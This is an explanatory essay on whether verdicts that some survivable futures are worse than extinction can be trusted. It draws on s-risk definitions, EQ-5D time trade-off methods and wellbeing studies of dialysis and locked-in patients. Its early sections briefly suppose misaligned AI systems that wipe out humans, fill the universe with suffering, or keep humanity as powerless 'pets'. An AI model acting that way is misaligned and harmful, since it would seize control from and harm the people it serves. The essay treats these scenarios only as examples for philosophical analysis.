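# How reliable are judgments that some survivable futures are worse than extinction?

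## What is being judged, and the argument for doubting it

Most people who study the long-run future treat human extinction as one of the worst things that could happen. Many of them also think it would be worse if humanity, or other beings able to feel, went on existing in sufficiently bad conditions. This judgment appears in academic papers on artificial intelligence (AI), in moral philosophy and in casual argument online. It matters in practice because money and talent used to keep humanity alive cannot also be used to make survival bearable. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a marked shift among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. A decade ago they worked mostly on events that would kill everyone, but now they work much more on dangers that humanity could survive, such as extreme concentration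 of power.

Nobody has lived in any of the futures in question, so anyone who ranks one of them below extinction is judging it from the outside. Psychologists have found that outsiders often misjudge what an unfamiliar life is like. This is a reason to question such rankings, though their reliability may vary a good deal with the kind of future.

A survivable future is a long-run outcome in which humans or other sentient beings go on existing, however badly. The judgment that some of these futures are worse than extinction has to cover very different cases. In a constrained future, people lack freedom, power or wealth but are not in constant severe pain. For example, AI systems far more capable than any person might run the world, feeding people, curing their illnesses and protecting them, but leaving them no say in anything that matters. In a future of extreme suffering, AI systems might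 spread beyond Earth and create enormous numbers of minds, human or not, that spend most of their existence in severe pain.

Some people rank even the comfortable version below death. A commenter on *the other side of the tidal wave*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, pictured a world in which AI goes as its makers hope and every human skill slowly becomes a commodity. To the commenter, this seemed worse in many ways than "just dying suddenly in an exploding ball of fire". The commenter wanted to be useful, have political capital and compete for status, and did not cite pain as a reason. Someone replied by asking how much of this was the pleasure of winning, and whether the people who lose such contests would feel the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, for outcomes like this one, in which people are safe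 and materially comfortable but adrift. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, who think of freedom as not living at another's mercy, also object that a pet depends on its owner's goodwill, however kind the owner is. That is a serious objection to such a world, but it falls short of claiming that the inhabitants would be better off dead.

### Extinction, existential risk and suffering risk

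Extinction means that no humans are left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from two other losses that public debate often groups with it: the loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and the loss of meaningful human agency, meaning influence over our collective future. In the comfortable but powerless world, people are still alive but have lost that agency.

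Existential risk covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of that definition includes futures in which billions of people are alive. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, for example, classifies a worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential catastrophe that could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. A dystopia is as bad as extinction if it forfeits everything good that the future might have held. To be worse, it has to contain so much bad that having no future at all would be better.

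David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition lumps together events that lead to vast suffering and events that merely end humanity or stunt it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they distinguished suffering risks, or s-risks, from existential risks. They defined an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that our actions could affect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has occurred on Earth so far.

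Neither definition requires the outcome to be worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy individuals in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk because the unhappy beings outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by a factor of roughly a hundred trillion. But it is not an existential risk, because there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one and the future has kept nearly all of its potential.

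The categories therefore cross. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* sorts outcomes by whether humans die out and whether there is immense suffering. The example in each cell is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend:

| | Humans die out | Humans do not die out |
|---|---|---|
| **Immense suffering** | The AI wipes out humans and simulates many civilisations of suffering aliens | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
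| **No immense suffering** | The AI wipes out humans | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering |

The upper-left cell can confuse comparisons between a bad future and extinction. Humans are gone but other minds go on suffering, so it is extinction in one sense and a dreadful survivable future in another. People who call a future worse than extinction are usually comparing it with the lower-left cell, where humans are gone and no vast suffering follows. The pets in the lower-right cell face an existential catastrophe, because humanity never becomes what it might have been, but they don't face a suffering catastrophe.

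### Three claims about bad lives and bad worlds

Sotala and Gloor arrive at fates worse than extinction by way of fates worse than death. Bostrom had charted risks by how many people they affect and how severe they are, so that death is "terminal" for one person and extinction is "terminal" for everyone. A later version of the chart had room for a severity beyond terminal, "hellish", but Bostrom placed no concrete outcome there. Sotala and Gloor filled the space: for one person, extended torture followed by death; for everyone, a "global hellscape". The analogy is a natural one, but it makes it easy to slide between three claims:

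- This life is worse than death for the one living it.
- This life should not have begun.
- This world is worse than an empty one.

Whether a life is worse than death is a question about someone who already exists, who has plans and attachments and may or may not have reason to go on. The LessWrong post *death vs suffering* contrasts people who think no amount of suffering could justify choosing death with those who think some amount would. It cites a Twitter poll by Spencer Greenberg about facing eleven months of terrible, constant pain with a 1 per cent chance of survival, in which 40.3 per cent said they would fight to the end and 59.7 per cent would seek euthanasia. The poll is a rough guide at best, because respondents were imagining the pain, and the small chance of survival gives even someone who accepts that some fates are worse than death a reason to hold out.

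One might reasonably set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one, because nobody yet exists who would lose anything if the life never began. The philosopher David Benatar has suggested that a life without a limb might not be worth starting but might still be worth continuing once somebody is living it. Other philosophers hold that the same level of wellbeing makes a life worth starting and worth continuing. The dispute matters for the far future because most of the beings who would live in it do not exist yet. If living people say in a survey that they are glad to go on, their answers are evidence about which lives are worth continuing, but they apply directly to which lives are worth starting only if the standard is the same for both.

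The claim about an empty world compares a whole population with no one. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, approaches it through population axiology, the theory of how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare. Any answer requires a way to weigh good lives against bad ones across many people. It also depends on how one values a world without people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, all the badness of extinction lies in the process, and the state afterwards is neither good nor bad. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because everything valuable that would have come later is lost. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct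 is better than continuing to exist.

In "A Bad Future", a scenario from *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026), ecological collapse has sharply reduced the population, the survivors agree that their future will be grim, and they all join a voluntary and painless death programme. Because the process is not horrific, the scenario isolates the comparison of outcomes. Akova argues that, on some views of welfare, extinction is preferable here to going on because it spares present people and future generations enormous suffering, and trying to prevent it might even be wrong. The scenario depends on Akova's stipulation that the survivors have forecast correctly. In practice, somebody has to make that forecast, and a sceptic will want to know how good people are at making it.

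### The zero point

Calling a life bad, and not merely worse than it might have been, requires a zero point, or neutral point, which is the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Sotala and Gloor use the idea in its simplest form, scoring a predominantly happy life +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0.

Zero is harder to locate on a scale that real people use. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) reports a pilot survey of 79 people in the UK. Researchers asked them at what point on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction life is no longer worth living, and the estimate was 1.26. When they asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, the estimate was 5.30. Someone who rates their life at 3 is therefore above the neutral point on the first wording and below it on the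 second.

Another approach sets zero at the point where a person would be indifferent between dying and going on living. This ties zero to the test for a life worth continuing. The weakness is that people also stay alive because they fear death or because others depend on them, so someone could be well below zero and still not want to die.

### The sceptical argument

Nobody seems to have made the full case for distrusting these judgments and drawn a conclusion from it about AI priorities. The argument below combines parts that different people have defended.

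1. We reach the verdict that a survivable future is worse than extinction mainly by imagining ourselves living in it.
2. Imagined verdicts on severely constrained lives come out too bleak.
3. The futures at issue resemble the lives on which researchers have shown that error.
4. Correcting the error would put many of these futures above extinction.

The conclusion is that people who rely on the uncorrected verdicts give too much priority, relative to extinction risks, to AI risks that matter mainly because of the suffering they would bring.

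Examples of judgments based on imagination are easy to find in this literature. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that these are "prospective evaluations" and not reports of experience. They then cite voluntary euthanasia as stronger evidence, because the people who choose death are already in the condition. The premise includes the word "mainly" because some ways of reaching the verdict don't rely on imagination in this sense. For example, a person may hold on principle that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and a more accurate picture of life in a constrained future would not affect that principle.

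The best-known support for the claim that people judge lives they only imagine too bleakly is the disability paradox, the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one. An essay at Econlib, an economics site, makes a similar point about poverty. Kind-hearted visitors who are used to being well off are more upset by the sight of poor people than poor people are by the sight of one another, and this emotion can lead the visitors to underestimate the merits of a growing population. The essay thus extends the argument from misjudged lives to a misjudged world, although its subject is population growth and not survival under AI. On related grounds, the economist Robin Hanson has defended a future of trillions of copied human minds, even if most of them work for bare subsistence.

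The premise about resemblance extends the findings from patients and the poor to people, or other minds, who do not exist yet. The pets in the table resemble today's disadvantaged people much more than the minds in constant agony do, so the premise may hold for only some AI futures.

The error must also be large enough that correcting it changes the verdict. An outsider can be wrong about how bad a life is and still be right that it is not worth living. Suppose observers imagine a constrained life at 1 on the ten-point scale, and the people living it report 3. The correction moves that life above 1.26, where the UK respondents thought life stops being worth living, but leaves it well below 5.30.

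The conclusion concerns only how bad these futures would be to live in, not how likely they are. A separate worry about likelihood, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, is that optimism bias, wishful thinking and a reluctance to contemplate horrors may lead people to expect too little future suffering. Someone could accept both that worry and the sceptical argument.

Althaus and Gloor also show how judgments about future lives affect which risks to prioritize. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering, H/S, is greater than one's "normative exchange rate", r, the amount of happiness one thinks it takes to counterbalance a unit of suffering. To use invented numbers, suppose someone expects 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and thinks suffering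 counts double, so that r is 2. The ratio is 1.5, which is less than r, so this person has reason to work on suffering risks first. But if 25 of the 40 units came from constrained futures that the person had pictured too bleakly, and the lives in them would really be neutral, the corrected ratio is 60/15, or 4, well above r. If all 40 units had instead come from minds in agony, the same correction would not have changed the ratio.

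## How people judge a state of health to be worse than death

Health economists have measured "worse than death" more often than anyone else, because a health service may have to choose between a drug that prolongs life and one that relieves symptoms, and it needs a common unit to compare them. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Economists give each state of health a value, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead, and multiply it by the time a patient spends in that state. Four years at 0.5 come to two QALYs. Time in a state valued below zero reduces the total, so by this measure the patient would be better off without those years.

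### The EQ-5D and its value sets

Much of the evidence comes from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on which people report their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, offers three answers per area (no problems, some problems, extreme problems), which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible states of health. A 2009 version offers five answers, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125. Researchers write each state as five digits, one for each area. In the three-level version, 11111 is full health and 11131 is extreme pain with no other problem.

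The digits only describe a person's health. Turning them into a number requires a value set, a statistical model that gives every possible state a value. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, wants these values to come from the public. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) requires researchers to interview a representative sample of the UK population and have them choose between options. Most people in such a sample have never been in the states they are valuing.

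*People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers built the older UK value set from interviews in the early 1990s. They recruited 3,395 members of the public, of whom 2,997 gave complete answers. Each person valued 13 imagined health states, and together they covered 45 of the 243 possible states. The researchers used a model to estimate values for the rest, so most of the states the set places below death are ones no respondent considered.

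### The time trade-off

The interviewers used a method called the time trade-off. For a state that the respondent considers better than death, it works as follows:

1. The respondent imagines living in the state for ten years and then dying.
2. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until the respondent finds the two lives equally good.
3. The value of the state is the number of healthy years divided by ten. Someone who thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years in the state has given it a value of 0.7.

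This procedure does not work when the respondent would rather die at once than live in the state for ten years, because no length of healthy life is short enough to be as bad as those ten years. The interviewer instead asks the respondent to compare immediate death with ten more years of life, spent first in the bad state and then in full health. The interviewer changes the number of years in each until the respondent is indifferent between that life and immediate death.

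Suppose a respondent says that four years in the state followed by six years of full health is as good as dying now. Dying now is worth 0, so the ten-year life is also worth 0. If *v* is the value of the state, then 4*v* + 6 = 0, and *v* is −6/4, or −1.5. In general, if *x* of the ten years must be healthy for the life to be as good as dying now, the value of the state is −*x*/(10 − *x*).

An earlier version of the task put the healthy years first. Researchers moved the bad years to the beginning because respondents might otherwise imagine killing themselves when the healthy years ran out, according to *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009).

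### How the method shapes negative values

Positive values cannot exceed 1, but the formula for negative values has no lower limit. Because it divides by the years in the bad state, the result becomes extremely negative as that time approaches zero. Researchers therefore usually rescale the negative values so that none falls below −1. One common way is to divide the healthy years by the full ten years instead of by the years in the bad state. The same answer from the respondent in the example then gives −6/10, or −0.6.

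| Years in the bad state | Healthy years needed to make up for them | Raw value | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 9 | −9 | −0.9 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 |

The last row shows the most extreme answer possible in the older UK study, where respondents could trade time in steps of three months. Devlin and colleagues point out that the lowest possible value would have been −9 with steps of a year and −119 with steps of a month. The researcher's choice of time unit therefore limits how low a value a state can receive.

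Rescaling can't change the sign of any one respondent's answer, but it can change the sign of an average, and value sets are built from averages. Suppose nineteen people value a state at 0.5 and a twentieth gives the most extreme answer in the table. The average of the raw values is about −1.5, so the state counts as worse than death, although nineteen of the twenty thought it was better. After rescaling, the average is about 0.43.

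Rescaling also makes cost-effectiveness studies value relief from states worse than death less than respondents do. In these studies, an improvement from −0.6 to 0 counts as much as one from 0 to 0.6. But a respondent whose answer was rescaled to −0.6 needed six healthy years to make up for four bad ones, so by that person's own reckoning, each year of the improvement is worth 1.5 healthy years.

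Few states in the older UK set have values close to zero. Devlin and colleagues cite an analysis in which the gaps between neighbouring states just above or below zero were at least twice as large as those elsewhere. They suspect the change of task is responsible. The interviewer has to ask outright whether the state is worse than being dead, which many people find disturbing, and respondents who say yes may then exaggerate how much worse it is.

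The lead-time trade-off avoids the switch by putting some healthy years at the start of every option. For example, the respondent might be asked how many healthy years, *x*, would be as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. The value of the state is (*x* − 10)/10. An answer of 14 years gives 0.4, and an answer of 4 years gives −0.6, because the respondent has given up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. This −0.6 needs no rescaling, and it reflects a much milder opinion than the −0.6 in the table, which was rescaled from −1.5.

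Devlin and colleagues tried the method on 109 members of the public in South Yorkshire, using ten moderate to severe states and a lead time of fifteen years. The method was workable, and the gap in values around zero seemed to disappear. But some respondents gave up all fifteen healthy years and still wanted to avoid the state, so the interviewers had to ask them an extra question. People who still preferred immediate death received a value of −4 in the main analysis and −1.5 in an alternative one. These answers are therefore much more reliable about whether a person considers a state worse than death than about how much worse.

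Devlin and colleagues also doubt that values should have a floor of −1. They mention torture and argue that there is no theoretical limit to how bad brief, extreme suffering can be. In QALY calculations, a year in a state valued at −3 cancels three years of full health, so living in full health until 53 and then dying at 54 after a year in that state is equivalent to dying at 50 after a life in full health. With a floor of −1, a year of agony, however severe, can cancel at most one healthy year. The floor does little harm in decisions about which psoriasis treatments to fund, but it would badly distort an estimate of a future of extreme suffering.

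### The dispute over "dead" as the anchor

Health states can have negative values only because economists set the value of being dead at zero. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), describes this as a convention that has taken considerable effort to sustain, because any state that people consider worse than being dead must then have a negative value, and researchers have to find a way to measure it.

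The rationale for the convention is that a dead person gains no QALYs, so time in a state exactly as good as being dead should not add any either. If zero were anywhere else, prolonging life in that state would count as a gain or a loss, even though respondents judged the state to be equal to being dead.

Many medical decisions don't depend on where the scale puts zero. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.3 to 0.5 for a year gains 0.2 QALYs, and would still gain 0.2 if every value on the scale were 0.1 higher. The position of zero matters only if the treatment changes how long people live. Religious belief, like fear of dying and concern for others, also affects how people answer questions about death, which makes the zero point less clear. Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* critically examines the zero for dead, the negative values, and the use of a simple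 average to combine individual preferences into a social value set.

An economist could therefore compare two treatments for migraine without the anchor, but comparing a bad future with extinction requires it, because the result depends on whether the lives in that future fall above or below zero.

### How many states fall below death

The share of health states that the public values below death differs greatly between value sets. It was about a third of the 243 states in the older UK set, but only 4.93 per cent of the 3,125 states in an early version of a five-level set for England. The lowest value was −0.281 in that early version and −0.285 in the final version, published in 2018.

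*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan et al., 2026) presents the newest set, based on 102 states valued by 1,200 adults from all four UK nations. The share of its states below zero can be estimated from summary figures in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026), which reports an average value of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084 across all 3,125 states. If the values followed a bell curve, about 13 per cent of them would be negative. This is an approximation, but the same method gives 33 per cent for the older set, which is close to the actual share.

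| Value set | Possible states | Share of states below death | Lowest value | English adults scoring below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older UK set | 243 | about a third | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, 2018 | 3,125 | about 5% | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2026 | 3,125 | roughly 13% (estimate) | −0.567 | 1.2% |

The last column comes from *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), which applied the value sets to answers from two national health surveys of about 7,000 adults each. It shows that few respondents were in these states, though the surveys covered only private households and so missed people in care homes.

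Part of the fall from a third to 5 per cent comes from the change in the questionnaire. As Biz and colleagues explain, the model behind the older set subtracts an extra 0.269 from the value of any state with an extreme problem in at least one area, and 211 of the 243 states (87 per cent) have one. With five possible answers instead of three, only 67 per cent of states include the worst one. The proportion of states rated worse than death would therefore tend to fall even if nobody's opinion had changed.

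The England set and the new UK set both use the five-level version of the questionnaire, so the questionnaire cannot be why they differ. The lowest value in the UK set is about twice as far below zero as the lowest in the England set. Among people with at least one severe problem, the new set gives scores 0.060 lower on average, and Cheng and colleagues attribute 0.054 of that to pain. They also report that an independent review raised concerns about some of the interviews for the England set and about how its makers had handled illogical answers. The criticisms remain contested, but NICE declined to use the England set and kept the older one.

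NICE has replaced it with a new UK set, in official use since 27 August 2026. Anyone who cites the 4.93 per cent figure as proof that the public hardly ever judges a state to be worse than death is relying on a set that NICE never accepted.

People who describe their own health as "very bad" still score well above zero on average on both five-level sets (0.243 on the UK set and 0.313 on the England set). So the public would not judge the typical severely ill person living at home to be better off dead.

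The change also affects which treatments look worthwhile. The new set gives most poor states of health a higher value, so an extra year of life in one of them counts for more and an improvement from poor to good health counts for less. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions. For the 17 on cancer drugs, which mostly prolong life, the QALY gains rose by an average of 12.5 per cent. For the 11 on drugs that improve the quality of life without extending it, the gains fell by 37.5 per cent. Similarly, giving bad lives a higher value favours keeping humanity alive over making its survival bearable.

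### Older Swedes in states "worse than death"

A value set records what outsiders think of a state. Bernfort and colleagues wanted to know how people living in states valued below zero feel about their lives. They used a postal survey on chronic pain sent to 10,000 people aged 65 and over in two municipalities in south-east Sweden, which produced 6,611 valid answers. The questionnaire included the EQ-5D, which the researchers scored with the older UK value set. Swedish authorities had often used that set because Sweden had none of its own.

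By that standard, 1.8 per cent of the respondents, or about 115 people, were in a state worse than death. Their average age was 81, compared with 76 for the other respondents, and two-thirds were women.

The survey also asked four questions about wellbeing. Among the people in states worse than death, about 45 per cent said they were happy or fairly happy, and the rest chose "not so happy". Similarly, 46 per cent called their life quite satisfactory, satisfactory or very satisfactory. When they rated the past four weeks, 57 per cent were a little or very dissatisfied. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, about a third were fairly to very satisfied, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied.

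Bernfort and colleagues conclude that most of these people probably would not judge themselves to be in a state worse than death, but the survey did not include a question about whether they would rather be dead. The evidence is good for the 45 per cent, because someone who is fairly happy is unlikely to think that death would be better, but it is weak for the other 55 per cent. Many unhappy people want to go on living, and the four questions do not distinguish them from those who do not.

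With 115 people, chance alone could also move the 45 per cent figure by nine points in either direction. Those who were too ill or confused to fill in a form are missing, and they may well be worse off than those who answered. The values came from British adults of all ages, and someone might dread a loss of mobility at 40 but accept it calmly at 85.

The study still undermines the older value set. The people whom the set placed below death were worse off on every measure than those it placed above, so the public ranked the states correctly but seems to have misjudged where they stand relative to death. Bernfort and colleagues suggest that the set may be miscalibrated in this way, and that respondents may have put too many states below zero because they had to imagine the states and because the task for negative values was awkward. Similarly, someone who imagines life under a permanent dictatorship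 could be right that it is much worse than life in a democracy but wrong that it is worse than no life at all.

### What seriously ill patients say, and whether they stand by it

Seriously ill people are closer to these conditions than a random sample of the public. The hospital survey that Sotala and Gloor relied on, *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses* (Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, 2016), asked 180 patients to rate a list of conditions on a scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". The majorities that Sotala and Gloor cite combine the two lowest ratings, so they include patients who thought a condition was neither better nor worse than death, and overstate how many would prefer to die. Far fewer patients gave such low ratings to using a wheelchair.

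So being ill doesn't by itself stop people from judging other conditions as harshly as healthy people do. But Sotala and Gloor concede that most of these patients were still predicting what those conditions would be like.

Such predictions can affect the medical treatment people receive, because people write them into advance directives, which are instructions for when they can no longer speak for themselves. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) is a review of research on whether these wishes last. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same over time. Seriously ill people were more consistent than healthy older adults, and decisions to refuse treatment were more stable than decisions to accept it. The studies that tracked changes in health found no consistent link between getting sicker and changing one's mind.

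In *Prospective Study of Health Status Preferences and Changes in Preferences Over Time in Older Adults* (2006), Fried and colleagues found that people with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease became more willing over time to accept a treatment that left them severely disabled. They interviewed the participants repeatedly for up to two years, asking whether they would accept treatments that left them in various states of health.

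This research offers only partial support for trusting judgments made in advance. A person who never experiences a condition can be consistently wrong about it. Refusing a treatment also doesn't necessarily mean that someone considers a state worse than death, since people refuse for other reasons, such as the burden on their families. And patients with permanent unconsciousness or advanced dementia, which many directives are about, can't tell anyone whether their predictions were right.

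### The public's valuations or the patients' own

Countries disagree about whose valuations of a health state to use. The UK and most other European countries prefer the public's, while Sweden prefers those of people who have experienced the state. The argument for using patients' valuations is that only patients know what the state is like. They tend to cope with it better than outsiders expect, so they usually value it more highly.

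The usual argument for using the public's valuations is that taxpayers fund the health service, so their expectations and preferences should guide it. Using the public's valuations can also benefit patients. Suppose people who have got used to a condition value it at 0.9, while the public values it at 0.5. A cure gains 0.1 QALYs a year on the patients' figure and 0.5 on the public's, so using the patients' figure would make the cure look like poor value for money.

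OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that people in a time trade-off interview consider their own health from a personal point of view, not how the health service should share out its money. This weakens the argument from taxation, because people can answer differently when researchers ask them about sharing out the money. Many would put better quality of life ahead of longer survival for patients near the end of life, whereas the new value set tends to favour drugs that extend life. Taxpayers may have a right to decide what their money is for, but that gives them no special insight into what it is like to be unable to walk or wash. Which verdict should prevail is partly a moral question, and the size of the disagreement depends on what people in such states report about their own lives.

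## What people with severe illness and paralysis report

The term "disability paradox" comes from Albrecht and Devlieger's *The disability paradox* (1999), for which they interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent called their quality of life good or excellent. People explained good and poor ratings in similar terms, by how far they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and how well they got on with those around them.

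Nearly half of this group did not call their lives good. Interview answers may also be too positive, because people may not want to seem like complainers to the family and carers they rely on, or may remember their best hours more easily than their dull ones. Recording people's moods as they occur would be a better test.

### A week of moods on dialysis

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, ran such a test with patients whose kidneys had failed and who depended on a machine to filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. Patients on this treatment must follow a strict diet and drink very little, but many can still work, exercise and go out. Earlier research had found that outsiders rate this life worse than patients do. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of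 life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

The researchers compared 49 patients from dialysis centres around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. For most of them, it beeped once at a random moment in each 90-minute period of the day, and they recorded the mood they had been in just before the beep, from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). The patients answered 39 times on average and the healthy people 43 times.

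Participants also estimated their mood in a typical week and, at the end, tried to recall the week just past. The controls imagined being on dialysis, and the researchers told most of them to suppose they had been on it for at least a year. The patients imagined they had never had kidney disease.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
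| Estimated beforehand for a typical week | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' average mood was pleasant and only 0.13 points below the controls', a difference that chance could explain. With 49 pairs, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of 0.23 points or more, so the patients may still have been slightly less happy. But the controls predicted that dialysis would make their lives unpleasant, lowering their mood by about 1.05 points from their own estimate of a typical week. That predicted drop is about eight times the measured gap.

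The sceptical argument depends on errors like this one, which are large enough to change a judgment. But this judgment was only about whether a typical moment would be pleasant. A score of −0.38 is closer to neutral than to "slightly unpleasant", and nobody asked the controls whether they would rather be dead.

Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the volunteers might have been unusually cheerful. To check, Riis and colleagues gave most of those who declined a single question about their average mood. Of the 126 patients who received it, 79 per cent answered, and their average was 0.74, almost the same as the participants'. The similarity is reassuring, but the question asked for the kind of summary rating that the handheld computers were meant to replace. The sample also lacked anyone who had already died or given up treatment.

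The patients reported only slightly more pain than the controls (1.4 against 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 6) and were no more tired. The study is therefore good evidence about a life full of medical restrictions, but it provides little evidence about lasting pain. Riis and colleagues add that people may also fear illness for its effects on their achievements, their identity or the meaning of their lives, which mood scores don't measure.

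### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome lose far more of their abilities than people on dialysis do. They are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. In its classic form, they can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

Healthy people tend to dread being locked in. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8 per cent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and 38.9 per cent were unsure. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* mentions another survey, of more than 3,000 people, in which more than half said they would not want to be kept alive.

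For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome. In 2008 they wrote to 168 members of a French association for locked-in patients, and 91 replied. They excluded 26 who had not answered all the questions about quality of life. The remaining 65 had all been locked in for more than a year, and half for at least eight years.

Respondents rated their wellbeing on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever been through, to +5, the best period of their life before the stroke. Bruno and colleagues chose this scale so that people would not simply compare themselves with other patients, and counted anyone at 0 or above as happy. By this standard, 47 people (72 per cent) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28 per cent) were unhappy, with a median of −4.

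Most of the 65 were comfortable with their personal relationships (82 per cent), although only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia, four (7 per cent) wished for it. Because so few people answered, the true figure among patients like these could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 per cent. Euthanasia was illegal in France, which may have affected what people were willing to say.

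These results suggest that most people in the sample did not consider their condition worse than death. But 58 per cent said they did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only 14 per cent of the unhappy respondents wanted resuscitation, and only about half of the happy ones did. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the reports of happiness harder to interpret.

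A happy person might refuse resuscitation for fear of waking up with further brain damage, or because they are content with the life they have had. Still, someone who thinks their life is well worth continuing would usually want doctors to save it. The researchers did not ask healthy people of the same age, so it is unclear how unusual these refusals are.

The resuscitation figure also makes the gap between patients and outsiders look smaller. Being kept alive is closer to resuscitation than to euthanasia, so the large share of healthy people who would not want to be kept alive is better compared with patients' views on resuscitation than with the 7 per cent of patients who wish for euthanasia. On resuscitation, the patients were about as negative as the healthy people in the larger survey. Patients and outsiders clearly disagree about how happy a locked-in person is, but they may disagree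 much less about whether doctors should go to great lengths to prolong such a life.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Of the 168 people whom Bruno and colleagues invited, 103 do not appear in the main results. The share of those invited who were happy could therefore range from 28 per cent (47 people), if all 103 were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if all 103 were happy. Both extremes are unlikely but consistent with the data. If the 26 people who gave incomplete replies were all unhappy, and the people who never replied resembled those who did, about 52 per cent were happy.

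The true figure may well be below 72 per cent. The 26 people left out of the analysis had more physical pain and less education than those included, and other research has linked both to a lower quality of life. Many respondents also needed a carer's help to fill in the form, which may have discouraged complaints, although the researchers asked helpers in writing not to influence the answers. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made locked-in patients look happier than they are.

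About 55 per cent of the 65 had recovered some speech, and 70 per cent could move a limb to some extent. The results are therefore mainly about people who have partly recovered from the classic form of the syndrome, and recovering speech was one of the factors associated with being happy. Undark also points out that members of patient associations tend to receive better care than other patients.

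A more basic problem is that a survey can reach only people who are still alive. According to Undark, one small study found that up to 75 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome die soon after the injury. The neurologist Steven Laureys, who worked on the French survey, said that many of the deaths he sees in intensive care follow a decision by doctors not to intervene. Later deaths reduce the sample further. *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome* (2003) followed up 29 patients after eleven years, by which time 16 had died. The researchers could interview only one survivor and the carers of eleven others.

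In the French survey, people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have gradually adapted, or unhappy people may have died sooner, for example because they had more complications or because doctors treated them less vigorously. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it was conducted at only one point in time.

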